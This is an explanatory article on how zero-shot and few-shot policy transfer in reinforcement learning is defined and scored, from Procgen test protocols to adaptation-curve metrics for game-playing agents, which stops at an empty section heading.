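# Zero-shot and few-shot policy transfer: how to measure fairly how learned agents adapt to unseen environments

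## What does it mean to test an agent in an environment it has not seen?

Policy transfer is the use of learned behaviour in environments other than the ones where it was learned. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A zero-shot test of transfer scores the program on its first attempt in an unfamiliar environment, while a few-shot test first allows it a small, stated amount of experience there. Researchers now use both kinds of test in work on simulated games, robots and language models that play games new to them. For either test, they must first decide which environments count as unfamiliar and how these differ from the familiar ones.

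### A game with one coin

CoinRun, a simple video game introduced by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the basic terms. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The agent is the program that controls the character. At every time step, it receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses an action, such as a jump. Its policy, here a neural network, is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles along the way kills the character. An attempt, also called an "episode" or "trial", ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The game gives a reward only for reaching the coin. The return is the total reward in one attempt, so if the coin is worth one point, the return is either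 1 or 0, and the average return is the share of attempts in which the character reaches the coin.

During training, an agent makes many attempts while an algorithm adjusts its network to make actions followed by higher rewards more likely. Software generates each CoinRun level from a number, so Cobbe and colleagues could train each agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. Agents with 100 training levels reached the coin in 99% of attempts on those levels and 67% of attempts on new ones. Agents with 16,000 training levels reached it in about 98% of attempts on both, so the two groups differed substantially only on new levels.

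### Contexts and expected return

The levels of CoinRun share their rules and differ in layout. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a family with a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of one environment. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the rewards. The contextual version adds a variable, the context, for whatever fixes one particular environment, such as a level number, a friction value or a goal. In symbols it is

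M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c))

Here S′ is the set of underlying states (in CoinRun, the positions of the character and the obstacles), A is the set of actions, and O is the set of observations. The function φ maps a state and a context to what the agent observes. R gives the rewards and T gives the transition probabilities. C is the set of contexts, p(s′|c) is the probability of starting in state s′ in context c, and p(c) is the probability of context c.

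The context differs from the rest of the state because T assigns probability zero to any step that changes c, so the context can change only between attempts. For example, a floor's slipperiness is part of the context if it stays the same throughout an attempt, but part of the rest of the state if the floor dries while the robot is walking on it. Under this definition, the agent may or may not observe its context. A CoinRun agent sees the picture but never the level number, whereas a robot instructed to pick up a fork receives part of its context in words.

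Training contexts, C_train, are the ones in which the agent may learn, and test contexts, C_test, the ones in which researchers score it. Restricting the model to either set means dropping all other contexts and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Write V(π, c) for the average return of policy π in context c, over many independent attempts that each start without memory of the others. The expected return over the test contexts is then

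J(π) = Σ p_test(c) · V(π, c), summed over every c in C_test

If an agent completes three equally likely levels 90%, 60% and 0% of the time, its J is 0.5. An agent that completes each level half the time has the same J, so a single average over a test set doesn't show how performance varies between levels.

Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot policy transfer as the problem of producing the policy with the highest expected return, J, on the test contexts, C_test, after a limited amount of interaction with the training contexts, C_train, alone. We still need to specify more exactly what the agent may work out during its one test attempt. The generalisation gap, which is the mean return in training contexts minus the mean return in test contexts, also needs a more exact definition and has weaknesses of its own.

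### The Procgen protocol

Much of the published evidence comes from Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One of the games is a revised CoinRun. Each game is one contextual Markov decision process whose contexts are level numbers. The default, hard setting has 500 training levels and 200 million time steps. The easy setting has 200 training levels and 25 million steps, and needs roughly an eighth of the computing. Kirk and colleagues use the easy setting as their worked example.

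In that version, a researcher picks a game and fixes 200 levels. The agent trains for 25 million steps, with each attempt on one of those levels chosen uniformly at random. This averages 125,000 steps per level. At a few hundred steps per attempt, the agent meets every level hundreds of times and has ample opportunity to memorise it. The researcher then stops all learning and averages the agent's return over levels drawn from the full distribution, meaning every level the generator can produce. This includes the 200 training levels, but the overlap hardly matters because the original CoinRun had 2³² possible level numbers, so a random draw would land on a training level about once in 21 million times.

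Procgen's designers deliberately limited the hard protocol's training set to 500 levels, near the point where generalisation starts to appear. In the Procgen experiments, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before their test scores matched their training scores.

The protocol is still in use, with variations. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows it by testing on all easy levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests only from level 200 upward, which removes the overlap and should change almost nothing else. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) departs further from the protocol, which is easy to miss because it also reports Procgen results after 25 million steps with 200 levels. Half of those levels are hard, however,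 and the reported score is the return on the same 200 levels. This is a reasonable way to measure how well an algorithm learns, but it does not measure performance on unseen levels, so the scores do not belong in the same table as the others.

### Two things called a seed

A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, but papers on this subject use the word in two unrelated ways. A level seed determines the layout of one level, so it identifies a context. In the phrase "mean over 10 seeds", a seed is usually a training run, in which an agent is trained once from its own random initialisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* uses both meanings in one appendix, with 200 level seeds and 10 seeds per method. OpenAI's released training code for Procgen keeps the two separate. Its options for the number of levels and the starting level select the contexts, while the names of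 the result folders end in a run number.

The confusion matters because scores from one trained agent, even on thousands of levels, don't show how a second training run would have turned out. It is also not always clear what varies between runs. Cobbe and colleagues repeated their main CoinRun experiment five times and generated new training levels each time, so the spread of results reflects luck in both training and the choice of levels. When they compared network designs on 500 levels, every run used the same 500, so the spread reflects luck in training on that set.

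The choice of test levels can be random too. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, points out that Procgen draws a fresh subset of levels for each evaluation unless the researcher fixes the draw. Keshari compared two network designs in the game Heist by scoring the same trained agents on three draws of held-out levels. The p-value, roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the designs were equal, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the draws. Whether the difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore depended on the draw.

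### Kinds of unseen

The order of Procgen's level numbers has no bearing on play, so the benchmark supports only tests on more levels from the same generator. More specific tests need contexts with named factors that a researcher can set. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulation with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1.

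| Test set | Relation to the training contexts | Example (friction, gravity) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out draws | New samples from the same distribution | Fresh pairs from the training procedure |
| Interpolation | Values between those in training | (0.75, 1), if training had values only on either side |
| Recombination | Familiar values in a new combination | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Extrapolation | At least one value outside the training range | (0.2, 0.5) or (1.1, 1.5) |

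The categories overlap. A new draw from a continuous range nearly always falls between earlier values, so *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses one test set for both new draws and interpolation, and another for extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues call recombination "combinatorial interpolation" and describe it in two ways, by separate values and as the region formed by joining the training points with straight lines. Only the first description fits their example, because (0.5, 0.5) lies outside that region.

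It is also the one that applies to non-numeric factors. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) treats a robot's instruction as an ordered list of subtasks. The training set is every list with a non-zero probability in the training data, and the test uses valid lists outside that set, made up of familiar subtasks.

### Why "unseen" does not fix the difficulty

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor, such as friction, to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, such as object type, and then extrapolation along an ordered factor. They expect extrapolation to an entirely new value of an unordered factor to be hardest. These differences in difficulty can be very large, and they can determine whether a test distinguishes between systems. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) covers robot tasks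 such as assembly and pushing with a stick. At one size of training data, every system succeeded in 100% of unseen tests from the training distribution, but three of those systems succeeded in only 25%, 36% and 88% of unseen extrapolation tests.

Recombination can be a milder test. *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025) tested agents as soon as their success rate in training reached 80%, and they succeeded at least 76% of the time on instruction combinations they had never received. An agent that had failed to learn its training task scored 25%, which is chance level.

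Which part of the environment is new matters as much as how much it differs from training. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a modified Procgen with two test sets, one with the training levels against new backgrounds and one with new levels against the training backgrounds. Robot research has similarly separated new scenes from new objects. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took a robot model that could already perform many tasks and trained it further, in simulation, to pick up household objects. Success rose by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes with familiar objects, and by up to 39 points with unseen objects. Training with a single object in as many as 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, whereas training with more objects helped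 with both new objects and new scenes. This is probably because a new scene mostly changes what the camera sees, while a new object may need a different grip.

Even test environments drawn from the same distribution can pose different problems. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents from 40 starting points in a small grid of four rooms and built two test sets of 40. The first set kept each training layout and goal but moved the agent. The second also changed the doorways to a layout absent from training. An agent could have reached any situation in the first set during training, so a policy that acts perfectly everywhere it could have gone must succeed there, even if it has simply memorised what to do. It could not have reached the second set, because no sequence of actions changes the doorways. In *Explore-Go*,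 by Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), the equivalent case is a new background colour, which the agent cannot change. A policy can perform arbitrarily badly with that colour even if it acts perfectly in every situation it could reach during training.

The difficulty also depends on the number and variety of training contexts. *π0.5* (2025) trained versions of a robot model on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes absent from the training data. Performance in the same test homes improved as training locations were added.

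A raw score on new levels can also look like modest transfer when the agent does no better than chance. Keshari found that a program pressing buttons at random completed about 32% of held-out Heist levels. Agents trained for 8 million steps completed about 29%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

### First contact and later improvement

Both measurements matter for deployment. Kirk and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is often too slow and too unsafe to start from nothing on a real road or with a real patient, so most learning has to happen in simulation or from recorded data. Even a policy that will keep learning must perform acceptably when it is first deployed. A fixed policy also has an advantage where safety checks are expensive, since every update may mean repeating them. But Korniak and colleagues note that today's general-purpose robot policies, though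 they can manage many new tasks without further training, still typically need a period of adaptation before they are reliable enough to use. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the two goals may conflict, since a policy that does well at first may not be the one that learns best afterwards.

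## Where does zero-shot transfer end and few-shot adaptation begin?

Kirk and colleagues place the boundary at the end of the first attempt. Within that attempt, the policy may base each action on the full history so far, meaning all earlier observations, actions and rewards. A recurrent neural network can represent such a policy because it carries part of its internal state from one time step to the next as a memory. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can stay the same throughout.

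Some researchers don't allow memory in a zero-shot test. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for a single policy that depends only on the current state, and they group policies that use their history with few-shot adaptation. An agent that uses memory could therefore count as few-shot under their definition and zero-shot under one that allows memory, even on the same test.

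### Two doors

For example, an agent stands in front of two identical doors, one of which hides a reward of 1. Opening the wrong door brings a penalty of 0.2, and the door then closes, so the room looks the same as before. The attempt ends when the agent finds the reward. There are two equally likely contexts, one for each position of the reward, and the agent can't see which one it is in.

An agent with memory opens one door and, if it is the wrong one, opens the other. Its return is 1 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its expected return is 0.9. No policy can do better on a first attempt, because the first choice is a guess.

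A memoryless agent must use the same action probabilities whenever the room looks the same. If it picks either door with equal probability at each step, it opens one wrong door on average before it finds the reward (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), so its expected return is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it always chooses the left door, it earns 1 in one context and gets stuck in the other, losing 0.2 on every try. With a limit of ten tries, its returns are 1 and −2, which average −0.5.

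None of these agents has earlier experience of the context, so 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 are all zero-shot scores by Kirk and colleagues' definition. The narrower definition excludes the agent with memory, so the best possible score under it is 0.8.

### Why a good first attempt may include exploration

The doors hide the context from the agent, but *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that much the same problem arises when the agent can see everything it needs. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map, which always identifies the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. It can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95%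 of new maps correctly, peeking is the better strategy in new zoos.

The difficulty is that many ways of reading maps fit the training zoos equally well, and the training data do not determine which of them is right. Ghosh and colleagues model this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an environment whose full state the agent can't see. They call their version an epistemic POMDP, since the agent's own lack of knowledge is what hides part of the state. Its construction has three steps:

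1. Start with a prior probability for each model M of how the environments might work.
2. Use the training data D to update these to posterior probabilities, P(M | D).
3. At the start of each attempt, draw one M from the posterior and keep it fixed until the attempt ends, without revealing it to the agent.

The return of a policy π in this POMDP is the average of its return J_M(π) over the models that remain possible:

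J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in the POMDP equals its expected return at the test, so the best policy for the POMDP is also the best zero-shot policy. Standard POMDP results then apply. The best policy generally needs memory, because early events in the attempt are evidence about which M is the true one. The best memoryless policy is generally partly random. Standard training produces a policy that is optimal under one possible M, which can do arbitrarily badly by comparison.

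Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a standard set of images. An agent sees one image and guesses its label until it guesses correctly, losing a point for each wrong guess. They trained a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned to give each image one fixed label. When its first guess for a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the attempt. They compared it with two modified versions, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training images, but both modified versions did better than the original on new ones.

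In this task, a memoryless agent should guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is correct. The same rule applies to the doors. Suppose the reward is behind the left door in 80% of contexts. Since √0.8 is twice √0.2, the best memoryless agent chooses left two thirds of the time, for an expected return of 0.84. Choosing left 80% of the time would yield only 0.8, because the agent would take too long to try the right-hand door when the reward is there. An agent with memory can try left first and then right, for an expected return of 0.96.

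Procgen also provides some evidence. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the 200 training levels and penalises each for differing from a combination of all four. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours, so it acts more randomly where they differ. Over five training runs, it scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less, so averaging several networks doesn't account for the whole gain. The researchers acknowledge that four policies represent the agent's uncertainty only crudely. The results support the argument but don't show how close LEEP comes to the best zero-shot policy.

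An agent can therefore explore during its first attempt in a zero-shot test, and may need to in order to score well. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how many attempts will follow.

### Counting the earlier attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many contexts so that it can learn quickly in a new one. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot chef that practises in many kitchens and then has to find the pots and spices in a customer's. The robot gets H attempts in the new context, and the first K of them are free, meaning that their returns do not count. Training maximises

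J(θ) = E[ G(K+1) + G(K+2) + … + G(H) ]

θ stands for everything that training adjusts, G(i) is the return of the i-th attempt, and the average is over contexts and chance. The survey calls K the "shot". With K = 0 and H = 1, the formula describes a single scored attempt, as in Kirk and colleagues' definition. But K = 0 alone does not make a test zero-shot, because when H is larger than 1, the agent can use earlier attempts to improve later ones.

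The values of K and H can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the room with two doors also has an exit that gives a reward of 0.96 and ends the attempt. In a single scored attempt, the agent should leave, since searching is worth only 0.9. If two attempts both count, it should leave both times, which yields 1.92, whereas searching once and then going straight to the reward yields 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. If the first attempt is unscored, it should search, and then earn 1 in the second. A designer who trains an agent for one of these tests and scores it on another may conclude that it adapts badly when it is only following its training objective. Beck and colleagues note more generally that unscored attempts favour riskier exploration.

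Papers also count attempts differently. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, where it often has to discover what happens when objects touch. They write k for the total number of attempts and report the score of the last one. Their zero-shot test has k = 1, and a test with k attempts allows k − 1 earlier ones. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe a k-shot test as k free attempts followed by a scored one, but they also use k for the number of attempts in a test that adds up all the returns. The vocabulary varies too:

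| Source | Notation when only the third attempt counts | Word for one attempt | Word for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | K = 2, H = 3 | episode | trial |
| Adaptive Agents Team | k = 3 | trial | episode |
| Grigsby and colleagues | k = 2 | attempt or episode | meta-trial |

A reader who compares "three-shot" results across papers could easily be comparing the third attempt with the fourth.

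What counts as one attempt is also a convention. If opening a wrong door ended the attempt and returned the agent to its starting point, the second door would belong to a second attempt, and the test would be few-shot instead of zero-shot even though the agent's experience was the same. Beck and colleagues formalize this equivalence by treating the whole series of attempts as one long attempt in a POMDP. The length of an attempt matters for the same reason. An AdA attempt lasts between 75 and 300 time steps, while a CoinRun attempt can last 1,000, more than three times AdA's longest. Steps in different games may not be equally informative, but the number of attempts is hard to interpret unless a paper also gives their length and explains what resets between them.

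### Memory and weight updates

One of the two ways an agent can carry experience from one attempt to the next is through memory. In RL², one of the two standard methods that Beck and colleagues describe, a recurrent network receives the current state and its previous action and reward at every time step. Its memory persists between attempts and is cleared only when the context changes. The weights stay fixed during the test, so all adaptation happens in the memory. AdA works the same way but uses a transformer, a type of network that can access stored earlier steps.

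The other method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), changes the weights. The agent first acts with its initial weights φ₀ and records what happens. It then estimates how its return would change with each weight, and takes a step in the direction of improvement:

φ₁ = φ₀ + α ∇J(φ₀)

where α sets the size of the step and ∇J(φ₀) is the estimated gradient of the return. Training chooses φ₀ so that the policy with weights φ₁ performs well. In the simplest case, the agent uses one attempt to compute the update and a second to score it, so K = 1 and H = 2.

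RL² and MAML can reach the same few-shot score after behaving very differently. RL² can change its behaviour after a single step, so it can adapt during its first attempt, whereas MAML adapts only after collecting complete attempts. However, RL² learns how to adapt from the training contexts and may fail in contexts unlike them. MAML's update is an ordinary learning rule, which under certain conditions can keep improving the agent in any context. A result for one method is therefore poor evidence about the other, even when both papers report "one-shot adaptation".

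### What "zero-shot reinforcement learning" supplies

In one research area, "zero-shot" describes a test that gives the agent no practice but a good deal of information. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, consider an agent that first learns from recordings of movement in an environment, without any rewards. The agent later receives a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and must immediately produce a good policy using only elementary computations, with no further learning or planning.

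One way to do this relies on successor features. The agent describes each state s with a list of numbers, φ(s), called features. During training, it prepares a large family of policies and learns to predict, for each one, the total of every feature along its future path, with later steps counting for less. Once a reward function r arrives, the agent looks for weights z that make the weighted sum of features as close as possible to the reward:

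z = argmin E[ (r(s) − φ(s)ᵀz)² ]

This is ordinary linear regression. For example, suppose one feature is 1 when a household robot is in the kitchen and another is 1 when it is on the stairs. A reward of 2 for the kitchen and −1 for the stairs gives z = (2, −1), and the robot runs the policy it has already prepared for those weights. The policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and the predictions are exact. In Touati and colleagues' experiments, the most consistent method was a relative of this one called forward-backward representations. Given a good set of recordings, it reached 85% of the performance of an algorithm that trained with the rewards.

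In the room with two doors, an agent given the reward function would know where the reward is, so its expected return on the first attempt would be 1. An agent that does everything right could therefore get a "zero-shot" score of 0.8, 0.9 or 1 in this room, depending on whether the test allows memory and whether it supplies the reward function.

Touati and colleagues distinguish between a new reward given as an explicit function and one given as samples, which are states paired with their rewards. They consider only the first case "truly zero-shot" and describe the second as few-shot with zero planning. Later work has often dropped this distinction. Grigsby and colleagues use "zero-shot reinforcement learning" for adaptation from a large set of reward-labelled data, and they observe that such methods are by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense of performing well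 on a first attempt with no earlier data.

This line of work also differs in what is new to the agent. Usually only the reward changes, so success is not evidence of transfer to new layouts or physics. Grigsby and colleagues tested this in a grid world where they could rearrange the cells and change each cell's reward. Agents of this type adapted to new rewards over six attempts when the arrangement was always the same. They failed when training covered several arrangements, although giving them a learned estimate of the current arrangement restored much of their ability. The agents had no ready-made labelled data and estimated z from the rewards they met during their own attempts, which made the tests few-shot in the sense of meta-reinforcement learning.

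Even the ban on learning at test time has loosened. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) compute an initial z from reward-labelled samples, then improve it over many gradient steps while keeping the network's weights fixed. They describe this as adaptation without training. No weights change, but repeatedly optimising z for a particular task goes beyond the elementary computation in the original definition.

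### The limit on what one policy can achieve

An agent with no information about its context has to use one policy for all contexts. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two standards for that policy. It is optimal "in expectation" if no other single policy has a higher average return over the contexts, and optimal "in instance" if it does as well as the best policy for whichever context it meets. They prove that, for some families of contexts, no single policy can be optimal in instance.

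The proof needs only one time step. Take M contexts and M actions, and let action i pay 1 in context i and 0 in every other context. An agent that knew its context would always earn 1. An agent that doesn't know it chooses action i with some fixed probability qᵢ. If context i has probability pᵢ, the agent's expected return is

Σ pᵢ qᵢ ≤ max pᵢ

The shortfall from the informed agent is therefore at least 1 − max pᵢ. If all M contexts are equally likely, this bound is (M − 1)/M, or 0.5 for two contexts and 0.9 for ten.

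The result assumes that training and test contexts are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that they share states, actions and attempt length but differ in rewards and transitions. It also assumes that the agent doesn't know which context it is in and that its policy depends only on the current state and time step. The proposition shows that a gap can occur in some families, so it does not imply a gap in every benchmark. For example, if a CoinRun agent can see everything that matters in the picture, one policy may in principle be optimal on every level. Memory can narrow the gap when an attempt has more than one step. In the doors example, it reduces the shortfall from 0.2 to 0.1.

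More training would not help in Ye and colleagues' example, since even an agent that knows the exact probability of each context has to guess. The zookeeper, however, could learn to read any map if it trained on enough zoos. A low zero-shot score can come from unavoidable guessing or from too few training contexts, and adding contexts helps only in the second case.

With further attempts in the same context, the agent no longer has to guess. Ye and colleagues measure progress by regret, the total shortfall from the context's best policy over all K attempts. Their algorithm first collects a small set of policies that together work well in nearly all contexts, along with the return expected from each. In the test, it runs the policy with the highest expected return and discards it if the actual returns don't match. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with K, the regret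 is at most of the order of √(CK), where C is the smallest number of contexts that together have nearly all the probability. The bound on the average shortfall per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to √(C/K), so four times as many attempts halve it.

Wang and colleagues summarise the contrast by saying that few-shot learning can find the optimal policy for an individual context, while zero-shot learning in general can't. Few-shot learning can still require many attempts. One is enough in the two-door example, but the general guarantee applies as the number of attempts grows. Getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, so reducing the permitted shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 100 times as many.

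Ye and colleagues also prove that the benefit of earlier training can fade. In one family of contexts, as the number of attempts goes to infinity, an agent that knows the exact distribution can reduce its total regret by at most a factor of 16 compared with an agent that knows nothing about it. Prior knowledge can matter less as the agent gains experience of the test context, so tests with few attempts are the most informative about what it learned in training.

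Researchers often normalise an agent's return by dividing it by the best possible return in each context, so that 1 means perfect. In Ye and colleagues' example with ten equally likely contexts, the best possible zero-shot agent would score 0.1 on this scale and look like a failure. With the two doors, an agent with memory can't exceed 0.9. A first-attempt score on this scale therefore reflects both the agent's mistakes and its lack of information that no agent could have had. The same is true of AdA's scores, because the Adaptive Agents Team divide by the reward of a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

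Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the distance to the single policy that does best on average. That is the fairer ceiling for a zero-shot score if that policy has the same information and the same use of memory as the agent. It is seldom available, because computing the best policy under uncertainty is intractable in all but the simplest problems, as Ghosh and colleagues note. Researchers who use each context's own optimum instead can still state that a score of 1 may be unattainable on the first attempt. For few-shot scores, each context's optimum is a more sensible target, because enough attempts can bring an agent close to it.

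### What a test can supply

The sources disagree mainly about what an agent may receive before or during the scored attempt. The options range from information about the context, through observation and practice, to demonstrations of what to do.

1. Nothing, apart from what the agent observes during the scored attempt. The report should still state whether the agent has memory.
2. A description of the task, such as an instruction in words. AdA's zero-shot test belongs here, because the agent receives an encoding of its goal, and in some tasks the rules of the world as well. A description may also be useless: as Beck and colleagues point out, a bare category label says nothing about a category that was absent from training.
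3. A reward function, or states labelled with their rewards, as in zero-shot reinforcement learning.
4. Unlabelled observations from the test context, such as images of a new kitchen. Kirk and colleagues list these among the ways to relax their zero-shot setting.
5. Earlier attempts, with changes to the agent's memory only, as in RL² and AdA.
6. Earlier attempts, with updates to the network's weights, as in MAML.
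7. Demonstrations, in which the agent observes someone else performing the task.

"Zero-shot" and "few-shot" are too coarse to capture these differences. Researchers have used "zero-shot" for rungs 1, 2 and 3, and the Adaptive Agents Team use "zero-shot prompting" for first-person demonstrations, which are on rung 7. Researchers use "few-shot" for rungs 5 and 6, and Touati and colleagues also use it for the labelled samples on rung 3. So two papers can use the same label for tests that give agents very different help, or different labels for nearly the same test.

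Stating the rung and the amount supplied removes most of this ambiguity. A higher rung doesn't always help the agent more, since a reward function can be more useful than several attempts, and a test may combine rungs. AdA's three-attempt test could be fully described as follows: the agent receives the goal encoding and two earlier attempts of up to 300 steps each, it keeps its memory between attempts, its weights stay fixed throughout, and the third attempt is scored.

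## How should improvement during testing be scored?

An adaptation curve plots an agent's score over several attempts in a test context against the amount of experience it has had there. Researchers usually summarise the curve in one or two numbers, and the choice of numbers can change how agents rank.

### Three agents and five attempts

Suppose three agents each make five attempts in the same test context, where the highest possible return is 10. The returns below are expected values, so luck does not affect them.

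| Agent | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 24 |

A has the best zero-shot score, which is the score on the first attempt. B and C tie for the best few-shot score, which is the score on the last attempt, after four earlier ones. A and B tie on total return. The adaptation gain, which is the last score minus the first, is 0 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C.

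The area under the curve usually means the total return or the average return per attempt. These rank agents identically when all agents make the same number of attempts. If a researcher instead joins the five points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, the first and last attempts get half the weight of the others. This breaks the tie, with A scoring 24 and B scoring 25.

The final level, or asymptotic performance, is the score at which more experience stops helping. B seems to have levelled off at 8, but C is still improving, so its last-attempt score may understate its final level. Taylor and Stone (2009), whose survey *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* set out many of these measures, warn that it can be hard to tell when a learner has converged and that waiting for convergence may take too long.

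Time to threshold is the amount of experience an agent needs to reach a chosen score. With a threshold of 5, A needs one attempt, B two and C three. With a threshold of 7, B needs three, C needs four, and A doesn't reach it in five attempts. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a low threshold mostly measures how quickly an agent adapts, while one near the optimum measures how well it eventually masters the task. A's result should appear as "more than five attempts", because an average over only the agents that succeed would hide the failure.

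### Why gain rewards a poor start

All of these numbers except time to threshold and the final level are weighted sums of the five returns. The table also includes three measures from recent work on language-model agents.

| Measure | Weights on attempts 1 to 5 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt score | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Last-attempt score | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
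| Total return | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Late-weighted average | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, divided by 15 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Adaptation gain | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Learning gain | −½, −½, 0, ½, ½ | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Learning slope | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The last three rows contain negative weights, so an agent can improve its result by doing worse early on. If C scored 0 on its first attempt, its adaptation gain would rise from 7 to 8. C beats B on all three measures of improvement even though it doesn't outscore B on any attempt.

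The late-weighted average comes from Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, who train language-model agents to improve between attempts. For a series of K attempts with returns J₁ to J_K and a highest possible return of J_max, they compute

W-AUC = Σ k · Jₖ / Σ k · J_max

where both sums run from k = 1 to K. A plain average treats a rising curve and its mirror image alike. If B's scores came in the reverse order, its total would still be 30, but its W-AUC would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. No weight is negative, so a bad start never helps. But the measure cannot separate A from C, which reach 0.6 in completely different ways.

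The learning gain and slope come from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times with the language model's weights fixed. The learning gain compares the average of the last few attempts with that of the first few (two at each end for five attempts, three for ten). Averaging makes it less sensitive to one unusual result. The slope is that of the best-fitting straight line through all the attempts.

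Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score in these games, 61.0 on a normalised scale, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. Qwen averaged 51.1 and had a learning gain of 25.2, compared with 23.0 for Claude.

Li and colleagues' results also include a tie much like the one between A and B. They gave the model Kimi K3 two ways to use earlier attempts. One put the complete record of those attempts in its prompt, and the other, a method from *EvoTest* (2025), used the record to rewrite the agent's guiding instructions. Both averaged 48.0, but the learning gain was 16.9 with the complete record and 1.8 with the rewritten instructions. The average alone doesn't show that difference, and someone who saw only the gain might conclude that the second agent was far worse, even though it earned just as much.

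A rising or falling curve does not always reflect learning. Li and colleagues also tested agents that kept nothing between attempts and so could not learn from earlier ones. Their learning gain was 0.3 with Kimi K3 and −5.1 with Claude Opus 5. These results could be due to chance or to differences in difficulty, since half the games change their characters, objects or layouts between attempts. Including an agent without memory therefore helps show how large a gain can arise without learning, though researchers still need a confidence interval for the gain.

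Another popular measure, the best score over all attempts, is flawed because it tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the agent learns nothing. In the same control, Kimi K3 without memory averaged 31.9, while its best attempts averaged 54.7.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the study of the agent AdA, ranks one agent above another only if the first does at least as well at every number of attempts and better at one or more (a Pareto improvement). It does not add early and late scores together. By this rule, B ranks above C despite C's larger gain, but neither A nor B ranks above the other because each does better at some number of attempts. The rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked, which is reasonable when the choice between them depends on how long they will be used.

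### Free and charged exploration

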